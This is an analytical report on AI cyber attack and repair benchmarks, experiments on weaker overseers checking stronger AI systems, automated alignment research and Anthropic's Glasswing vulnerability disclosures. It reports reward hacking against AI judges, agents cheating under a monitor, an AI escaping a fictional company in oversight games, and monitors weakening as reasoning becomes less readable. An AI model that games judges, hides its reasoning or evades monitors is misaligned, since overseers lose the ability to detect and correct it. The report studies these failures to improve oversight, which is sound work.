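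The systems took about 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and the average task cost about $152. A company with 1,000 programs could run one task on each for about $152,000, though a thorough search might take many tasks per program.

The totals overstate how well any single system did, because a flaw counts as found if any of the seven teams found it. Planting flaws let the organisers calculate what share the systems missed, but only for the kinds of flaw they thought of. The systems also found 18 real flaws and repaired 11 of them, but nobody knows how many real flaws they missed.

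BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark from researchers led by a team at Stanford University, scores AI agents on finding, exploiting and repairing 40 real software flaws. Companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. In the exploit and repair tasks, the agent gets a description of the flaw. A repair counts only if the known attack stops working and the software still runs properly.

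| Agent | Finds a flaw | Exploits a described flaw | Repairs a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, with the o3 model | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

Defence looks well ahead on these scores, but a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and finding flaws was by far the hardest task. If Codex repaired the flaws it found as reliably as the ones the researchers described, it would find and repair only about 11% of all the flaws in the test. Even when a program's flaws are known, an agent that repairs each one 90% of the time would repair all of them in only 35% of cases if there were ten, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

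The agents tested in BountyBench are now old. Early users of Mythos Preview found 10,000 flaws, which suggests that AI has since become much better at finding them. High repair scores on well-known flaws may also partly reflect memorisation. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which up to 35% of the text in models' answers matched a popular software benchmark word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks elsewhere. An AI that has seen a published fix can repeat it without being able to repair a new flaw.

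### Attackers against defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which AI attackers and defenders competed directly on a platform for hacking contests. In each 15-minute match, two teams received copies of the same vulnerable machine. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own copy and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

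| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders had a clear lead when any repair counted as a success. The lead disappeared when the service also had to keep running, because 14 of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw had some downtime. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, and people had to redirect them. A successful attack decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the winner was the team that kept its services running better.

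The stricter standard is the right one because downtime can do as much damage as an attack. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the two sides were close to equal under this standard, but the sample is too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Treating the 46 teams as independent also makes the sample look larger than it was, because both teams in a match had the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both repaired something or neither did. This also makes the defenders' original lead less certain.

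The two sides also started with unequal access. Defenders had full administrator access to their own machines, while attackers had only an address. This is realistic, but it means the scores reflect performance at two different jobs, not the relative skill of equally placed opponents. Two of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the study ends by recommending that software to defenders. The downtime result is probably the most trustworthy because it is the least flattering to AI defenders.

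### What the tests leave out

When the Astra models worked on Zero Energy, the network had automated protection but no security team to investigate alarms or disconnect computers. AISI's earlier ranges also let models set off alarms without penalty. An alert team could change the results considerably, especially for slow attackers. If the team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would finish only about 1% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4-hour run about 20% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes according to Engadget, would finish 57% of the time.

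The 10% is invented, and a model that tried to stay hidden might work more slowly or leave fewer traces. Still, the calculation shows why speed deserves more attention than it gets in a test without defenders. Finishing in 15 hours instead of 43 mainly saves money in such a test, but it could multiply the attacker's chances against a security team by almost 20.

Test networks are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in hospitals and factories. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that older industrial systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security controls. Cloud services and constant human activity might slow an AI attacker, but old equipment would probably help it.

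Repair tests also cover little of what attackers do. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

Repair tests also usually end once the patch works, so they leave out the slow steps of approving and installing it. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. An AI system can produce a working patch that quickly in a competition, but a hospital may not be able to install it in that time if its equipment must run around the clock.

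Headline scores also rarely reflect false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to real attacks. If it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, the security team gets about 10,000 alarms a day, only about ten of them real. The monitor would do very well in a test that reported only the share of attacks it caught, but the team could not investigate all those alarms and would soon ignore most of them.

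The tests leave out some obstacles that real attackers face, which makes attack look easier than it is. A criminal has to get around a model's safeguards or find a good enough open-weight model, and then usually has to get into the network without the head start that AISI gave its models. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to the Astra models during 2027, so the first obstacle may not last long.

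### Why perfect scores cannot show who is ahead

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, and it can then hide large differences between them. Under METR's formula for time horizons, with natural logarithms and $\beta = 1$, a model whose 50% horizon is 100 hours succeeds at 89% of 12-hour tasks, and one whose horizon is 1,000 hours succeeds at 99%. On six such tasks, the weaker model would get a perfect score about half the time, so the two models could get the same score despite a tenfold difference in their horizons.

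It is therefore risky to conclude from matching scores that two models are equally dangerous. Some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Because both scores are below the maximum, they are reasonable evidence that the two models have similar skills on short tasks. They are much weaker evidence about long attacks, where the later version of Mythos Preview did better.

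The problem affects public tests especially. In July 2026, David Slater of Armadin, which uses AI to test clients' security, said its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers are "very far away" from measuring whether AI can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin benefits if customers take AI attacks seriously, but AISI's failure to anticipate the Zero Energy result supports his point about the tests.

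Harder tests can measure further progress for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses a benchmark called FrontierCyber, which includes real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, so the benchmark still has room to register progress. But GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. The top tier may not remain unsolved for long.

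Even an unsaturated attack test cannot show whether attack or defence is ahead if it contains no defender. Suppose one AI breaks into every test network and another, in a separate test, repairs 90% of the flaws it receives. The attacker's score is higher, but the defender's repairs might have prevented those same break-ins.

A better comparison would measure how much defence raises the cost of attack. Researchers could use automated hardening, in which one AI repeatedly attacks a system and another repairs the weaknesses it exposes. A new attacker would then try the hardened system, because the defender may have learned to block only the first attacker's methods. If a successful attack cost $168 before hardening and $1,680 afterwards, and the hardening itself cost $500, researchers would have a direct estimate of the offence-defence balance for that system. The system would have to keep running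 throughout the test, because the defender could otherwise prevent attacks by shutting it down.

Cost remains a useful measure even when every attack succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the newer model did so at about 40% of the cost. AISI plans to strengthen the range's network isolation and test models that start outside the network as well as inside. It has also said it will add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure how often attackers are caught.

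## Experiments on weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Unlike most hacking tests, experiments on oversight always include a defender, the overseer, which is usually less capable than the system it checks. Researchers show the overseer, a human or an AI, the stronger system's work and count how often it reaches the right verdict. Overseers can do well when the task favours them, for example because answers are easy to check. Without such an advantage, they mostly fail against much stronger systems. A slower takeoff helps only if people use the time to create that kind of advantage.

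### Why a weaker overseer might succeed

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can work out which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a weaker programmer can test a stronger programmer's code by running it. Checking has a large advantage in mathematics and software, but a small one for something like a ten-year research plan, which nobody can test by running it.

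Rival systems can also expose each other's errors. A juror who knows nothing about bridges can learn a lot from two engineers on opposite sides, because each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a scheme called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win would learn to be honest.

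But judges make mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a check that passes a false claim even when a person carries it out properly and a person carrying out the check wrongly. If the first error happens in 20% of checks and the second in 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 25% of the time and three independent checks less than 2% of the time. Real checks are rarely independent, since an argument that misleads someone once may well mislead them again.

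### Debate and weak teachers before 2025

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate helped judges more than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In both studies, the debaters could read the text and the judge could not.

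Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than helping the judge follow difficult reasoning. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

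Burns and colleagues took a different approach in 2023. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the student sometimes outperformed its teacher. Researchers measure success at this "weak-to-strong" training by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

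If the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 80% with perfect teaching but actually scores 75%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap.

These methods have been used mostly in research experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Human judges in 2026

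The best recent evidence on human judges is encouraging but weaker than it first appears. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, then either read an exchange between AI systems or questioned a single AI system, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. In one example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never flew has to decide whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

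People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Under consultancy, where an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but more than half of it could have come from confusion, because accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50% if the debate had left everyone guessing. The final accuracy matches 53 correct answers out of 92. With so few people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Debate probably helped, but this experiment does not show that a person can reliably judge a stronger AI.

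Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion among the judges brought no improvement. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A company could act on these confident verdicts and send the rest for closer study, but the rest made up 72% of all verdicts here.

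AI judges benefited from debate less consistently than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small open-weight model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The study's title slightly overstates the result, because several AI judges started near 85% and had much less room to improve than the people did. When the researchers gave AI judges an initial belief, which was false for half of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. Still, a company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI judges could not assume that debate would help the AI judges.

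### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their version, one AI solves a coding or logic problem, an equally strong critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, compared with seeing only the solver's defence. Judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.

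In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It is also fairly encouraging about whether oversight can keep pace, because the critic can be as new as the system it criticises. Progress in AI then improves both, which helps oversight as long as the judge keeps checking what the critic says. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, which limits the computation needed.

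Debate can also reduce reward hacking, in which a model may learn to earn high scores from an AI judge instead of solving the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy began to fall, but adding a critic maintained accuracy for much longer.

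Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, although the gap was under five percentage points. Debate's ability to sustain accuracy as training continues matters more, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

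Without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this for mathematics but would make it hard to explain a complicated flaw. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points, which would make a weak judge's task easier.

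### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A result for one pair of models says little about the next pair. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the whole relationship. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini", and rated them with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

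$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal scores, each side wins 50% of the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model has separate scores as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared both with its general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability $g$ as follows:

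$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a player is too weak for extra general capability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at noughts and crosses. In between, each extra point of general capability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. The models roughly followed this curve in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, so Engels and colleagues then fitted such curves, or just their sloping part, to the oversight games.

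| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general capability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret opponent | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right one of two debaters | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
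| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in debate, so across a 400-point gap, debate did less than two percentage points better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other three games.

The 400-point gap is also larger than any the researchers could observe. Their strongest model scored 1,377 on Chatbot Arena and their weakest 1,103, a difference of 274. The success rates in the table come from extending the fitted lines, on the assumption that skill does not level off and that the Guard's side uses the best number of oversight steps.

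The games are also simpler than real oversight. The models played a deceptive role because the researchers told them to, and a third AI decided who had won each wargame. More capable Houdinis in Backdoor Code produced working flaws more often, but their flaws were no harder to spot, which is more hopeful. Models from early 2025 may be a poor guide to current ones on that point.

The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The differences in slope are more useful because they suggest that the form of oversight matters. Engels and colleagues recommend forms in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater capability than its opponent does.

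### Overseeing in steps

A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger system through intermediate ones. A trusted model checks one that is slightly more capable. If that model passes, it checks the next, and so on. Each check is easier than checking the strongest system directly, but every check has to succeed.

Suppose the final system is $\Delta$ points more capable than the first overseer and there are $n$ equal steps. Let $a$ be the overseer's built-in advantage, the number of points by which it outscores an equally capable opponent at this particular game. If skill on both sides rises one point for each point of general capability, the formula in the paper becomes

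$$P = \left[\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}}\right]^n$$

For a gap of 400 points, it gives these chances of success:

| Steps | No built-in advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap into steps lowers its chance of success. It has a 24% chance at each 200-point step and must succeed at both, so its overall chance is about 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case. With a 400-point advantage, each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. The overall success rate is lower with four steps than with two, because there are more chances to fail.

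The advantage matters far more than the number of steps. Choosing the best number of steps adds eight points in the middle column, while moving from the first column to the second adds at least 41.

### Where extra time helps

The formula does not include time, so a company that takes two years to cross the 400 points instead of six months has the same chance of success if it uses the same overseers and the same steps.

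Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" that makes this easier to see. Suppose each round of oversight fails with probability $q$, a failure is permanent, and a round takes place every $\tau$ months. The chance of still having control falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2} = \tau \, \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - q)}$$

months. With a 10% failure rate and a round every six months, that is a little over three years. With a round every twelve months, it is more than six and a half. But if the slower company needs the same number of rounds to reach a given capability, it is no more likely to arrive there safely. People get more years before a probable failure, which is worth having, though it is not what most advocates of a slow takeoff are hoping for.

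To improve the odds, someone has to use the months. A developer could train and check more intermediate models, which in the middle column raises the chance from 50% to 58%. Better oversight methods could do more. Suppose research adds 15 points a month to an overseer that starts with no advantage. After six months it has 90 points and a 14% chance of overseeing the stronger system in a single step. After 24 months it has 360 points and a 44% chance. (The 15 points are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.)

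With more time, developers can also make second attempts. The formula treats every failure as final, but a developer may notice that a check has failed and repeat it before relying on the new model. If each attempt succeeds half the time, and the developer notices half the failures and tries once more, the chance of success rises from 50% to 62.5%. A company racing a competitor might skip the second attempt.

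All this assumes that oversight research moves at a fixed human pace. It could go faster if AI did much of the work, as Carlsmith hopes AI will in his "sweet spot".

### AI systems that do safety research

Anthropic has tested this idea twice in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one test, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

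The winning method did less well in other settings. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system. That failure is not conclusive, because Anthropic tried only one idea that way and used a simple score. Still, the method's earlier success may depend heavily on the two small models used.

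Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents then shared their results and tried again.

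Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the distance to perfect behaviour it closed, taking the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden for each failure to see whether the agents had improved behaviour or only test scores.

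Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance on each of the ten failures. The best methods also helped on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a person $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one person working the full eight hours allowed, although this excludes the cost of training the models.

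The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Luck also inflates the best score out of 150. If every method were equally good and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 would still beat the average by about eight points.

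Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, exaggerate the difference further because the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study is much stronger evidence that agents can test ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas than people. Starting the agents from human ideas made no measurable difference.

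Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result bears most directly on oversight, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year. The result also covers only the ten failures the researchers measured, while Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

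### Research that nobody can mark

The agents did well where they could use a benchmark to check within the hour whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI works for days at a time. One machine can run 1,440 half-hour experiments in a month, but only ten that take three days. They therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

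Much safety research also produces arguments instead of scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if the AIs doing the research were entirely honest. Small error rates compound across findings, as they do across the steps of a break-in. If the case for trusting a new model rests on 20 findings, it could easily contain such an error even though the developer feels confident in it.

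AI reviewers are not yet good enough to remove this worry. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and their choices changed with the order in which the proposals were presented. They also favoured detailed, conventional designs even when the detail contained the flaw. Real proposals would be harder to judge, because they can have several weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison.

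People can also notice a mistake without changing their verdict, in which case their oversight gives little protection. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Rating teaching videos is very different from AI safety work, and these experts had no reason to suspect serious danger.

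If checking results is the slowest step, a thousand more AI researchers will mostly add to the backlog of unchecked results. Slower growth in capability would then help by giving people time to check results before the next model depends on them.

### Why a weakening signal matters for pace

Current models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read, which gives their overseers a large advantage. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

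In the stepwise calculation, readable reasoning is part of the overseer's built-in advantage $a$. If it accounts for 200 points of a 400-point advantage, losing it cuts the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger from 50% to 24%.

This also sets a minimum time between generations. Suppose again that research adds 15 points a month to overseers' advantage, and that each new generation of models removes 150 because its reasoning is harder to read. Overseers break even with ten months between generations. With six months, they lose a net 60 points per generation, and with twelve, they gain 30. If monitorability declined faster, they would need more time between generations, or much better research, to break even.

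A weaker signal also makes it harder to know which of these situations people are in. If a monitor raises half as many alarms about a new model, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. In Anthropic's August study, the monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. Anthropic thought it had probably caught most cases because the agents still tended to reveal misbehaviour in their reasoning. If it caught 90% of the cheating, the true rate was 2.7%. A future monitor that caught only 30% would report the same 2.4% if the true rate were 8%.

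One company cannot preserve readable reasoning by itself. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other developers would follow OpenAI's example and go further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without a standard, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to accept slower or more expensive models than its rivals'.

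## Software defence in practice

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people repair them. The fullest record of this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searched widely used open-source software itself. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Most of the delay came from checking each flaw, repairing it and getting the repair onto users' computers.

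### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

Anyone may read and reuse open-source software, and volunteers maintain much of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published in May, describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a customer could have typed her password into a fake bank site without noticing.

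Claude first produces a candidate, meaning a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, write and release a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch.

Anthropic (2026) tracks most of these stages on a public dashboard. The dashboard's May counts are still available in the company's update, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

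| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Checking candidate vulnerabilities takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, Claude had produced over 29,000 candidates in six months and people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if Claude found nothing more.

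Repair is even slower. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week, while the number patched rose by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and some reports will turn out not to need a fix. But even if maintainers had patched flaws at three times the rate Anthropic knows of, the backlog would still have grown.

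In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allowed them, its count had probably missed some patches, and the people who repair open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason now explains much less. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patches by early September. Even if all 421 were for flaws reported by 22 May, nearly three quarters of the flaws reported by that date had passed the 90-day deadline without a known patch.

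Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical and had reported by May, compared with about 22 of the 1,066 less serious ones. This order is sensible, though minor flaws can matter when an attacker combines several.

None of these counts covers installation. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, and Lohn and Jackson's older data suggest that installation often takes months.

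### Why the counts disagree

Different people have described Glasswing as a triumph and as a failure, partly because they divide different numbers by one another.

| Date | Fixed | Out of | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 75 | 530 | Serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects |
| October | over 9,300 | about 135,000 | Verified flaws, nearly all found by Glasswing partners |
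| November | 217 | 37,966 | Fixes marked in Anthropic's ledger, out of all open-source candidates |
| November | 629 | 5,087 | Known patches, out of all flaws reported to open-source projects |

The figure of 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post by Patrick Garrity, who calls the result a staggering failure. But nobody had yet checked most of the 37,966 candidates or reported them to maintainers, who therefore could not have fixed them. The 5,087 reported flaws are a fairer basis for judging how well repair works.

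The two November counts of fixes also differ, although both describe Anthropic's update of 2 November. VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in the ledger, a public list where Anthropic registers its findings and reveals details later. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger held another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. The two groups total 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reported flaws. VulnCheck and Anthropic are therefore counting nearly the same flaws, but about 400 that the dashboard treats as patched still appear in the ledger as only reported. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and keeps details secret until a deadline passes, and either practice could explain the gap.

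VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November and concluded that repair had stalled, but patches on the dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, close to the earlier pace. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. It has traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and such entries often appear once a fix is available. Some may concern commercial software, however.

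VulnCheck also reads too much into duplicates, which rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. It takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed flaws that Anthropic had yet to report. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. A flaw that was already known goes under "withdrawn", a category with 419 entries that also includes retractions and corrections. Claude had mostly found the same flaws twice. This reflects less badly on Anthropic, but the candidate total still overstates the number of distinct flaws, because duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger.

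The October figures describe a different population. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source scans found about 5,500 between April and October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the number of patches and adds that only 33 organisations supplied data. These organisations also sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, which may be right, but the partners who answered the survey could easily be the ones with the most to report.

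Both companies have a commercial stake in the argument. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, so it benefits from large totals. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, and its product looks more valuable if raw discovery seems overrated. VulnCheck's central complaint still holds after the corrections, because only one in eight reported flaws had a known patch after seven months of work.

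### When a finding is not a vulnerability

Maintainers complain most loudly about the quality of the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck found that curl had published 34 of them. Of those, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. According to Garrity, curl had received five findings from Mythos in May, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

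The maintainers of OpenSSL, another encryption library, had a much better experience. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that early AI reports were "appalling" but Anthropic's are as good as people's and sometimes better. He finds them especially useful when they include a working attack, because an engineer can then confirm the problem immediately. Anthropic also had professional testers examine 97 serious findings across 48 projects. The testers judged 85 fit to report and 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and rejected one.

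Both accounts can be true. Suppose Claude produces 20 false reports for every project it scans. If a project has 80 real flaws that it can find, 80% of its reports will be correct. If a carefully checked project has only five such flaws, the share falls to 20%. The same tool will therefore seem worse to a maintainer who has spent years removing flaws than to one who hasn't.

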